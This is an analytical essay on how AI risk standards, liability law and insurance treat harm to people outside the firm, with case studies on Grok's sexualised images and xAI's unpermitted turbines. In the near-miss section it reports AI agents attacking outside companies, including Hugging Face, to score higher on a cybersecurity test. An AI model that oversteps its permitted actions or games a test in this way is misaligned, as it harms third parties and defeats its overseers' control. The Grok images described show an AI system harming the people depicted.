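Under ISO/IEC 42001, an impact finding does not by itself stop a deployment. The organisation should set out in its procedures how it uses the assessment, including "whether it can trigger reviews and approvals". Designated managers then approve the risk treatment plan and accept the residual risk. If a system fails the organisation's documented tests, the organisation should reconsider the intended use or manage the deficiencies. A certification auditor could presumably object if the firm had never carried out an impact assessment or had ignored its own release rules, but would find it harder to object if the firm had considered the findings, obtained the right signature and launched version B.

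An organisation can set itself a stronger rule. As CMS explain, ISO/IEC 42005 recommends thresholds for sensitive uses and procedures for referring difficult cases upwards, and asks organisations to specify who signs off an assessment and when they need outside validation. The debt-collection firm could require the board's consent before launching any system expected to pursue more than ten people wrongly in a year. This would stop version B at least until the board met, but the board could then approve it. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* pairs the approval clause with the part of NIST's framework about making teams and individuals accountable, which is also internal to the organisation.

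NIST itself is firmer, advising that when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment "should cease in a safe ..." until the organisation can manage the risks sufficiently. Since the framework is voluntary, the organisation decides whether this advice applies to its situation and whether to follow it. NIST concedes that using the framework alone will not create the accountability and incentives that effective risk management needs.

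If an EU institution can't reduce the risks of a planned system by reasonable means, it has to find another solution, and the EDPS points out that the institution must consult it in advance. The EDPS's legal powers include banning the processing of personal data. Among these schemes, this is the clearest case in which a finding about harm to other people can lead an outsider to block a system, and it depends on data protection law rather than on the definition of risk.

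There is little public evidence on how often impact findings stop or change a system. ISO/IEC 42005 is recent, and under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation decides which outsiders, if any, may see the results. Schellman, an audit firm, describes how one company, StackAware, carried out both a risk assessment and an impact assessment. StackAware's concerns included political bias and infringement of other people's copyright. Its impact assessment also considered legal and public policy issues, including some related to its use of OpenAI's speech-to-text service. Schellman recommends using the impact assessment to inform the risk assessment. StackAware's experience suggests that a company can do both, but a single account from an audit firm can't establish whether companies usually act on impact findings when a profitable product is at stake.

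The advice companies receive gives some indication of their motives. CMS present ISO/IEC 42005 to in-house lawyers as a tool for managing legal, regulatory and reputational risk, and add that it can help a company stand out in client pitches. These are the company's own interests, though they are sensible reasons to pay for an assessment, and the assessment may well benefit outsiders too. An assessor with those interests in mind would probably spend more time on harms that could end up in court than on harms to 1,000 people who never complain.

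### When the added objective costs money

In the original example, the two versions of the debt-collection caller earned the same profit, so a firm that cared at all about wrongful calls would choose version A. Suppose instead that version A avoids mistakes by checking every number against a register, which costs 50p a call. Over 100,000 calls a year, the checks cost £50,000 and spare 1,000 people a wrongful call, or £50 per person.

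The firm has now adopted an objective of not pursuing people who owe nothing, so version B does worse on that objective and better on profit. The definition of risk covers both effects but does not determine which matters more. That depends on the figure the firm puts on each case, and nobody has asked the people who receive the calls what figure they would choose. If the firm treats each wrongful pursuit as equivalent to a £30 loss, version B comes out £20,000 ahead, and the firm can launch it after a thorough assessment. At £70, version A comes out ahead by the same amount.

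The firm could instead treat the objective as a limit, such as no more than ten wrongful pursuits a year. Version B would then fail however much money it saved. Safety rules often work like this, and so do many legal prohibitions. An organisation can set such a limit in its risk criteria, so the management definition allows strong protection for outsiders, but it equally allows an organisation to give their interests little weight.

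According to CMS, organisations following ISO/IEC 42005 should document how their objectives interact. This would at least let readers of the assessment see the £30 figure. That would be useful to a regulator, or to a director who hadn't realised what the firm was assuming, but it wouldn't establish what the figure should be.

### Who can drop the objective

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to ensure that AI objectives exist and fit the organisation's strategic direction. The organisation must monitor these objectives, communicate them and update them "as appropriate". It also decides which requirements of interested parties, the standard's term for stakeholders, it will address through the management system. None of these clauses requires the consent of the people an objective protects. The debt-collection firm could therefore adopt its objective about wrongful calls in a good year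 and remove it when profits fell, as long as it followed its own procedure for changes.

NIST leaves similar discretion to those in charge, saying that governing authorities can determine the policies that direct an organisation's mission, goals, values and risk tolerance. This is a fair description of how organisations work. But even if those authorities are conscientious, outsiders depend on their continuing goodwill, which matters most when protecting outsiders is expensive.

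Legal duties are harder to drop. An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 has to commit to meeting applicable requirements and take them into account in its objectives. If the law forbids demands for money that people don't owe, the firm still has that duty after deleting the objective from its list. The neutrality defence is most convincing here, because a legislature can decide which interests an organisation must protect, and the organisation can use the same risk management process to protect them. Where no law protects an interest, the defence shows only that the firm could have counted the harm.

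Legislatures can withdraw protections too. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit mandatory sustainability reporting to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. This would exempt most of the companies that the 2022 directive was due to cover from reporting on double materiality. People outside those companies could at least follow the proposal and lobby against it, which they could hardly do if managers privately dropped a voluntary objective.

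## Externalities: how much of the harm to others returns to the organisation

An organisation with no objective about outsiders may still lose money when it harms them. Victims can sue, regulators can impose fines, customers can leave and insurers can raise premiums. Nearly every company has profit as an objective, so a defender of the management definition can argue that its risk assessment will include harm to other people anyway. Managers can drop a voluntary objective, but they would still face the lawsuits. The strength of this defence depends on how much the organisation loses relative to the harm it causes.

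### Taxing harm, or bargaining over it

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on other people and isn't reflected in what the actor pays or earns. The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), although the word came later. One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks into the woods beside the line. If the railway doesn't compensate the landowners for burnt trees, it has too little reason to prevent fires. Pigou thought the state could correct such cases with a tax.

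Checking every number would cost the debt-collection firm £50,000 a year and spare 1,000 people a wrongful call. If each of them would pay £60 to avoid the call, the total harm is £60,000. A tax of £60 per wrongful call would make the checks cheaper than paying the tax, so the firm would adopt them even if its objectives did not include protecting people from these calls.

Ronald Coase replied in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the people involved could sometimes solve the problem themselves. If the firm has a right to make the calls, the 1,000 people could jointly offer it £55,000 to check its numbers, and both sides would gain. If they have a right to be left alone, the firm would have to pay them at least £60,000 for permission, so it would rather spend £50,000 on checks. The firm checks its numbers either way, but in the first case the 1,000 people pay it £55,000 to do so.

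Bargaining works only if everyone knows about the harm, the law is clear about who has which right, and the parties can negotiate and enforce a deal cheaply. The people on the firm's list don't know they are on it until the phone rings, and each would prefer to let the other 999 pay. Coase himself thought bargaining was often too expensive in practice. It is more realistic between an AI provider and its business customers, because they already have a contract to negotiate over, which third parties by definition lack.

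### A formula for what returns

Without a tax or a bargain, outsiders depend mainly on the courts. The organisation's expected cost from a possible harm is then roughly

*p* × *q* × min(*H*, *W*),

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *q* the chance that the organisation has to pay if it happens, *H* the size of the harm and *W* the most that the organisation can pay. The minimum is there because nobody can collect more than the organisation has. The expected harm is *p* × *H*, so the share that returns is *q* × min(1, *W*/*H*). The probability cancels out, which means that a rarer disaster is no better represented in the firm's accounts than a common one.

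If a firm worth €500 million has an AI system with a one in a thousand chance each year of causing €10 billion of damage, the expected harm is €10 million a year. The firm can lose no more than it is worth, so if victims have an even chance of winning in court, its expected cost is 0.001 × 0.5 × €500 million, or €0.25 million a year, which is 2.5% of the expected harm.

| | *p* | *q* | *H* | Expected harm | Expected cost to the firm | Share returned |
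|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disaster | 0.001 | 0.5 | €10 billion | €10 million | €0.25 million | 2.5% |
| Serious injury to one person | 0.05 | 0.9 | €4 million | €0.2 million | €0.18 million | 90% |
| €20 lost by each of a million people | 1 | 0 | €20 million | €20 million | €0 | 0% |

The defence is strong in the second case, where one victim has a large loss, a good lawyer and a solvent defendant. Suppose that in the first case a precaution costing €1 million a year would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent €5 million of expected harm but save the firm only €125,000, so a manager who looks only at the firm's finances would reject it.

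A much richer company would have a larger *W*. If the firm were worth €100 billion, the share returned in the first case would rise to 50%, limited only by the difficulty of winning in court. But a rich company can put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets, since a parent company doesn't normally owe its subsidiary's debts.

The third case involves the largest expected harm in the table, yet the firm pays nothing. Nobody spends €200 on a lawyer to recover €20, and many of the million people affected may never notice the loss. The debt-collection firm's wrongful calls are similar. Class actions, in which one lawsuit covers everyone with the same complaint, can change this. In 2025 the AI developer Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies of books. That is far more than the price of a copy, partly because US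 copyright law sets damages that authors can claim without proving how much they lost. A legislature can therefore make a company pay for scattered losses, and even pay more than the losses themselves, but for most kinds of AI harm no legislature has set such damages.

The formula leaves out lost sales. A scandal sometimes costs a company more than the original harm was worth. But customers stop buying only if they hear about the harm and care about it, and victims who never bought from the company can't take their business elsewhere.

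Changing the definition of risk wouldn't by itself change any of these payments. In the first case, a harm-centred assessment would record €10 million of expected harm, while an assessment based on the firm's finances would record €0.25 million. The firm would pay for only 2.5% of the harm under either assessment. The definition does affect whether a director or regulator reading the assessment would see the other €9.75 million.

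### Defendants who cannot pay

The economist Steven Shavell analysed the effect of a limited *W* in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A defendant is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court orders. Shavell showed that if such a defendant is liable for all the harm it causes, it takes too little care and is too willing to engage in the dangerous activity. It also buys too little insurance, because part of the premium would cover losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

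Shavell also found that the result depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Suppose the precaution that halves the chance of disaster costs €200,000 instead of €1 million. Under strict liability, the precaution still saves the firm only €125,000, so the firm doesn't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution frees the firm from liability and saves it €250,000, so the firm takes it. Negligence seems the more lenient rule, but it can therefore lead a firm with limited assets to take more care. However, a court has to know what reasonable care is, and few people could say with confidence what it requires of a company training a new kind of AI model.

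Compulsory insurance is one remedy, provided an insurer is willing to sell the policy. If the law required the firm to carry €5 billion of cover, the expected payout would rise from €0.25 million to €2.5 million, and the insurer would charge for it. The insurer would also want to inspect the system, and could offer a lower premium to a firm that took the precaution.

### Paying for near misses

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposed another remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Weil calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be so large that no court could make the developer pay for it. Since victims couldn't collect after such a disaster, he wants courts to make developers pay beforehand, when an AI system does limited damage that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's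 own loss, to reflect the larger risk the developer took.

In the example, the firm's expected cost is €9.75 million a year less than the expected harm. Suppose the same weakness in the system also has a 10% chance each year of causing a minor incident with €20 million of damage, for which the firm always pays. Punitive damages of €97.5 million per minor incident would make up the difference, and the firm could afford them. If the chance of a minor incident were only 1%, the punitive damages would have to be €975 million, which is more than the firm has. The proposal therefore works best for dangers that often cause minor incidents first, and it does nothing about a disaster that no minor incident precedes.

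An incident in the summer of 2026 shows why the idea is attractive. A group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked outside companies, including the software platform Hugging Face. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Ordinary compensation would cover only the minimal damage. The Institute for Law & AI has published an argument similar to Weil's, that developers should face consequences for limited harms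 that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely.

The objections are partly practical. A court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen, and experts on AI disagree about such probabilities by factors of a hundred or more. US courts also generally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so a developer that was merely careless would escape them unless the law changed. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation. A punitive award of €97.5 million on top of €20 million in compensation would probably pass that test, but one of €975 million would not. Weil does have some support from *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Court upheld a much higher ratio, partly because of the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused.

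A developer that expects to pay for near misses also has more reason to hide them, so the proposal needs reporting rules. According to a press release from the California State Senate, the state's SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it creates no new liability for harms that AI systems cause.

### Who pays for AI harm now

The US government has made this defence part of its AI policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would do more for safety than new rules, as Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm, or face unspecified consequences.

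Existing law may not make organisations answer for the harm their agents do to others. Eastland found few precedents on who pays for damage by a rogue agent, or on how careful a developer has to be. A model's behaviour depends on both the company that built it and the business that uses it, so each can blame the other. The main US hacking law also requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted on its own. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Weil warned that an agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible. In the formula, *q* may be close to zero for some of the harms that worry people most.

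Lawsuits over harm to users have had somewhat more success. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to continue a product liability claim against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The ruling was preliminary, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the company was liable. A stranger harmed by an agent has no account with the company behind it and may not know which model was responsible.

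Several proposals in Congress would make it easier for victims to win. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is aimed at third parties more generally (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*), and would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. By contrast, the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill (text at congress.wiki), would usually require someone claiming a defective design to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk. That is hard to prove for a victim who can't inspect the model, and even the developer may not know why the model did what it did.

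The draft SAFE AI Act goes further than most by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A developer could no longer defend itself by pointing out that nobody told the agent to attack anyone. But the draft has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. The sponsors also plan civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stronger protections, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The emergency powers matter because liability alone can't make a company pay more than it owns.

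Contracts can undo some of the effect of liability rules, for example if a developer makes its customers promise to cover its legal costs. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would void such promises. It would also allow class actions and prohibit developers from forcing victims into private arbitration. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish information about their models. VentureBeat reported that doctors and lawyers who use AI would remain liable to their patients and clients. Where the developer is protected, these professionals would bear the cost of the harm, even though the developer is best placed to fix the model.

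Critics say that strict liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI publication replies that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This reply is good if developers also receive all the benefits they create. But a company that sells a cheap medical model receives only part of the value to patients, so if it had to pay for all the harm, it might hold back a model that did more good than harm. The reply is much stronger for catastrophic risks, where the uncompensated harm could be far larger than any uncompensated benefit.

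The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, let courts presume that a developer's fault caused the harm. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation. A revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, covers software, including AI. It compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a purely financial loss or an unfair decision. A person whom the bank's loan model wrongly rejected would have to seek compensation under other laws.

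### Insurers' reluctance

Insurance is supposed to turn a rare, ruinous claim into a predictable yearly cost, so that a manager sees the risk in the budget before anyone is hurt. Some insurers are instead withdrawing cover for AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

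Insurers have reason to be cautious about covering AI. An insurer can cover thousands of houses against fire because they rarely burn down together, but if thousands of its customers use the same AI model, one fault could produce thousands of claims in a week. Insurers also have few past losses from which to calculate a premium. Some still see an opportunity, and in 2025 underwriters at Lloyd's of London began to cover losses from malfunctioning AI tools through a start-up called Armilla.

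An insurance exclusion may make a rich company more careful than a premium would, because the company's own money is at stake. But a poor company without insurance has little to lose and could pay its victims little compensation.

### Restraint as a benefit to others

Externalities can also be benefits. A developer that takes longer to secure a dangerous model reduces the risk for everyone, including its competitors, and usually bears the cost alone. An assessment based on the developer's own objectives includes all of the lost revenue but leaves out most of the benefit.

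Suppose each of five developers can slow down at a cost of €100 million, and each slowdown reduces every developer's expected losses by €40 million. A developer that slows down alone spends €100 million to gain €40 million. If all five slow down, each spends €100 million and gains €200 million. But if one then speeds up again, it avoids the €100 million cost and still gains €160 million from the other four slowdowns, which leaves it €60 million better off than if it had cooperated. Economists call such a developer a free rider. The situation is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting, although all would do better if they all cooperated. The benefit to the rest of the world makes a slowdown more valuable, but it doesn't change any developer's own costs or gains.

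People inside the industry describe much the same problem. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

Anthropic has nevertheless slowed down somewhat. In November 2026 Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). Pretraining is the first main stage of building a model. No incident prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling it "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

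The six-week delay gives the rest of the world much less than six weeks of extra time. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group suspects this is slightly too low. On that estimate, everyone else would gain at most about a fourteenth of the delay. The gap is only partly due to free riding, because Anthropic's other research also continued during the delay. The estimate leaves out any benefit from the model being safer when it arrives.

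Amodei argues that a company can recover some of what it gives up through restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which careful companies attract better staff and their competitors copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Investors also didn't seem to mind the delay, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Reuters figures in Parekh (2026), *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially since the essay contained several other announcements. But to the extent that restraint attracts staff and investors, its benefits return to the company and an ordinary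 risk assessment can include them.

Those rewards depend on what recruits and investors can observe. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei also proposes a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. Anthropic has committed on its own to a 14-day wait.

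## People who never use the system, and society as a whole

A company faces consequences for harming people, or earns credit for sparing them, only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the company. This often doesn't happen when the people harmed never used the system. A customer who gets bad advice from a chatbot has an account, a record of the conversation and somewhere to complain. A woman whose photograph a stranger alters with the same chatbot may have none of these, and may not know the picture exists.

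### Whom an AI system can reach

| Person | Example | What the company is likely to know about them |
|---|---|---|
| User | Someone who asks a chatbot for tax advice | Account, prompts, complaints |
| Person the system decides about | A loan applicant | Application and result |
| Person depicted or imitated | A woman in an altered photograph, or a singer with a cloned voice | A picture or recording, often without a name |
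| Bystander | A pedestrian whom a delivery robot knocks over | At most some sensor data |
| Neighbour of the infrastructure | A family living near a data centre's power plant | An address in a permit file, if there is one |
| Member of the public | A voter who no longer knows which recordings to believe | Nothing |

Everyone below the first row, including the loan applicant, is a non-user. Most non-users are also third parties, but an applicant who already banks with the lender is not, because they have a contract with it.

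The term "interested party" in ISO/IEC 42001, like "stakeholder" in ISO 31000, covers people in all six rows. It fits the last row least well because it covers the public only as millions of separate people, each with a small stake, and not as a society that needs working courts and elections.

The EU AI Act applies to "affected persons" in the EU but doesn't define them. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed a definition covering anyone subject to an AI system or otherwise affected by it, but negotiators left it out of the final text. In its everyday sense the term is about as broad as ISO's. But the Act gives a right to an explanation only to people subject to a significant decision that a deployer made using certain high-risk systems. The loan applicant has this right, while the woman in the photograph and the family near the power plant do not. The Act also requires deployers to disclose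 deepfakes, which helps the people who see a fake picture more than the person in it.

### Why companies miss non-users

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave it or complain to it. Users of an AI system can usually do both, but non-users can't cancel someone else's subscription, and a family living near a power plant can get away from it only by moving.

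People who never use a system also have a harder time complaining about it. Companies tend to put the button for reporting problems inside the product, where people without an account may not find it. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach, but a person first has to learn of the harm and work out which system caused it.

Non-users have no contract that might prompt the company to list what it owes them, and they leave no usage data. A developer can see when users cancel, rephrase a request or give an answer a low rating. If a user asks for an altered photograph of a stranger, likes the result and shares it, the developer's figures show a satisfied customer. An assessor therefore has little evidence of harm to non-users under any definition of risk, and may also have little reason to look for it under an objective-relative one.

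### Sexualised images made with Grok

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owned the social network X. From December 2024, paying X users could tag Grok in a post and ask it to edit a picture, and Grok would post the result publicly in reply, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. A year later, X opened image generation to all its users. On 31 December 2025, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok generated more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

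Many of the requests were to undress women in real photographs. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the total were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a higher figure of about three million, partly because it also counted images of men and children. Its sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated that there were more than 23,000 in 11 days. Because the sample contained so few, chance alone could make that estimate about a fifth too high or too low.

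Four of the people depicted are suing xAI in California. Three are X users who say they found altered pictures of themselves in the first days of January. The fourth, who is not alleged to use X, says her father used Grok to sexualise pictures of her as a child. Nobody shared those images on X, so no X user could have reported them, and she seems to have learned of them only through her father's arrest. She is clearly a third party. The other three have a contract with X, which gave them a way to report the images, but xAI now cites its terms in asking the court to move the case to Texas.

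Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, is also suing xAI. According to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), her lawyers allege that Grok's standing instructions included "assume good intent". If so, the instructions gave the user the benefit of the doubt and left the person in the picture less protected.

The episode seems to have been good for business at first. On 6 January X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December, according to BNN Bloomberg's *French prosecutors suspect Musk encouraged deepfakes row to inflate X value* (2026). French prosecutors suspect somebody may have deliberately stirred up the controversy before a stock market listing, but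 nobody has proved this. If xAI's objectives included attracting users, an assessor following ISO's definition would have recorded the early effect as a positive deviation.

X's first public response put the responsibility on users. On 3 January, it warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, in a statement quoted by Michigan Public (2026). Malaysia's communications regulator demanded safeguards that day and again on 8 January. According to The Star's *MCMC blocks Grok AI chatbot over sexually explicit content* (2026), the regulator found that X's replies relied mainly on user reports and didn't address the tool's design.

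On 8 January, X limited Grok's image creation on the platform to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. On 14 January, California announced an investigation, and 28 civil society groups asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores (The Jakarta Post, *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*, 2026). Late that day, nine days after one woman wrote "Immediately delete this" about a picture of herself, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

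The order of events and the remedy both suggest that governments influenced the company more than the women did, although public anger influenced the governments. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reported that xAI also promised to block content where it was illegal. This makes sense for a company that wants to stay in its markets, but a woman's humiliation doesn't depend on the law where the user lives. The next morning, free users could still edit images through another button on X and on Grok's own website and app.

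By April, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, was formally reporting the harm as a risk to the company. It warned investors of lawsuits and "loss of access to certain markets", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). This was the right way to describe the risk, since a prospectus is for investors. The summary in OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) adds that SpaceX reserved over $500 million for potential litigation losses. That is about 0.03% of the $1.75 trillion valuation at which SpaceX planned to go public, and it may also cover other lawsuits.

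The definition of risk is only partly to blame, because X already had a legal duty to look beyond its own objectives. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess the risks their services create for society. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The reports treated the protection of minors mainly as a matter of checking ages and controlling access to the platform. This approach considers children as users, but a child can appear in a Grok picture without ever having opened X.

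The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced an inquiry into whether X had properly assessed Grok's risks. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened its own case on 12 January and had reached no finding by mid-October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

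### Air pollution from a data centre's power plant

The people who live near xAI's turbines may have even less to do with Grok. The company runs the chatbot partly from Colossus 2, a South Memphis data centre powered by gas turbines in nearby Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP (2026), a civil rights organisation, alleges in a lawsuit that xAI and a subsidiary installed 27 turbines there between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Tens of thousands of people live nearby, and Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) describes the community as predominantly Black.

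The turbines can generate up to 495 megawatts, as much as a conventional power plant, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which represents the NAACP. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* puts the alleged annual emissions at over 5,000 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The lawsuit is about permits, so the court hasn't had to decide whether the turbines made anyone ill.

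xAI's turbines served an objective from the start by supplying electricity its data centre needed. The neighbours had been raising concerns for months before the lawsuit, but the harm to them did not clearly affect xAI's objectives until it threatened the company's permits. The NAACP notified xAI in February 2026 and sued on 14 April. By May, SpaceX's prospectus listed the litigation as a threat to required permits, Moneywise reported.

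Mississippi's environmental regulator approved a permit for 41 turbines on 10 March, and the NAACP and two other groups appealed. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, then accused xAI of adding more turbines without permits in *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026). Earthjustice, which also represents them, published thermal footage of unpermitted turbines running nearly two weeks after the US Environmental Protection Agency had ruled that they needed permits. These accounts come from one side, but there is little sign that the neighbours' objections have made xAI run fewer turbines. SpaceX's disclosure of nearly $3 billion for gas turbines, reported in Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO filing reveals nearly $3 billion investment in gas turbines*, suggests that the number will grow.

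The size of the possible penalties may help explain this. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 per day of violation. If the court counted one violation a day, a full year would cost xAI about $45 million, or 1.5% of the planned investment. In May, the NAACP also asked for an order to switch the turbines off, which would matter far more.

On 30 October a federal judge, Debra Brown, refused to dismiss the case, rejecting xAI's argument that the turbines were "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution plan (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026). She hasn't yet decided whether the company broke the law.

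### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm from AI. Individual harm wrongfully sets back a person's interests. Collective harm does the same to a group, such as people whom a face recognition system identifies less accurately because of their skin colour. Societal harm sets back an interest of society as a whole, such as democracy, equality or the rule of law, and can affect people who suffered no individual harm.

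The Grok case probably involved individual, group and societal harm. The images harmed each woman they depicted. They also harmed women as a group. Computer Weekly reported that, in an analysis by the research organisation AI Forensics, 81% of the images of people in minimal clothing showed someone presenting as a woman. If such images lead women to stop posting photographs or standing for office, the harm extends to society, including people whom Grok never depicted.

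Smuha argues that laws built around individual complaints deal badly with societal harm. Each person's loss may be small or go unnoticed. Sometimes everyone also loses equally, so nobody has a special claim to bring to court.

A slow loss of trust in recordings shows how hard this is for a risk assessor. Suppose that believing a fake recording costs a person £20 on average, and that checking a recording takes £1 worth of time and always gives the right answer. If a share *s* of recordings are fake, believing them all without checking costs an average of £20 × *s* per recording, so checking becomes worthwhile once *s* exceeds 5%.

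Suppose there are no fakes until 20 companies each release a tool for making them, and each tool adds 0.3 percentage points to the share of recordings that are fake. The total reaches 6%, so people start to check everything. Someone who comes across ten important recordings a year loses £10 a year, which hardly anyone would sue over, but a country of 60 million such people loses £600 million.

If one company withdrew its tool, the share would fall to 5.7% and people would still check every recording. Each company could therefore truthfully say that withdrawing its own tool would save nothing, even though the 20 tools together cost the country £600 million a year. An assessor could instead assign each company £30 million, an equal part of the total, but would need to know what the other 19 were doing.

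A single company could therefore list the loss of trust in its risk register, but couldn't measure it from its own records. Changing the definition of risk wouldn't solve this, because an assessor who counted harm to everyone would still find that one tool made no difference by itself. A gradual loss of human influence over decisions could go unnoticed in the same way, as each company automates a little more.

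The £600 million is also only the sum of individual losses. If courts can no longer rely on recordings, or politicians can dismiss genuine ones as fakes, the harm to society goes beyond the time people spend checking.

Smuha looks to environmental law for remedies, and the Southaven case shows why. Regulators can measure pollution in the air regardless of who emitted it. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI* reports that the NAACP and its allies are appealing xAI's permit, arguing that the data behind it understate pollution from both xAI's plant and other nearby facilities. US law also lets citizens enforce air pollution rules themselves. Judge Brown upheld that right, and the court rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the suit, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). People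 who worry about trust in recordings have no comparable measurements or right to sue.

### What incident databases record

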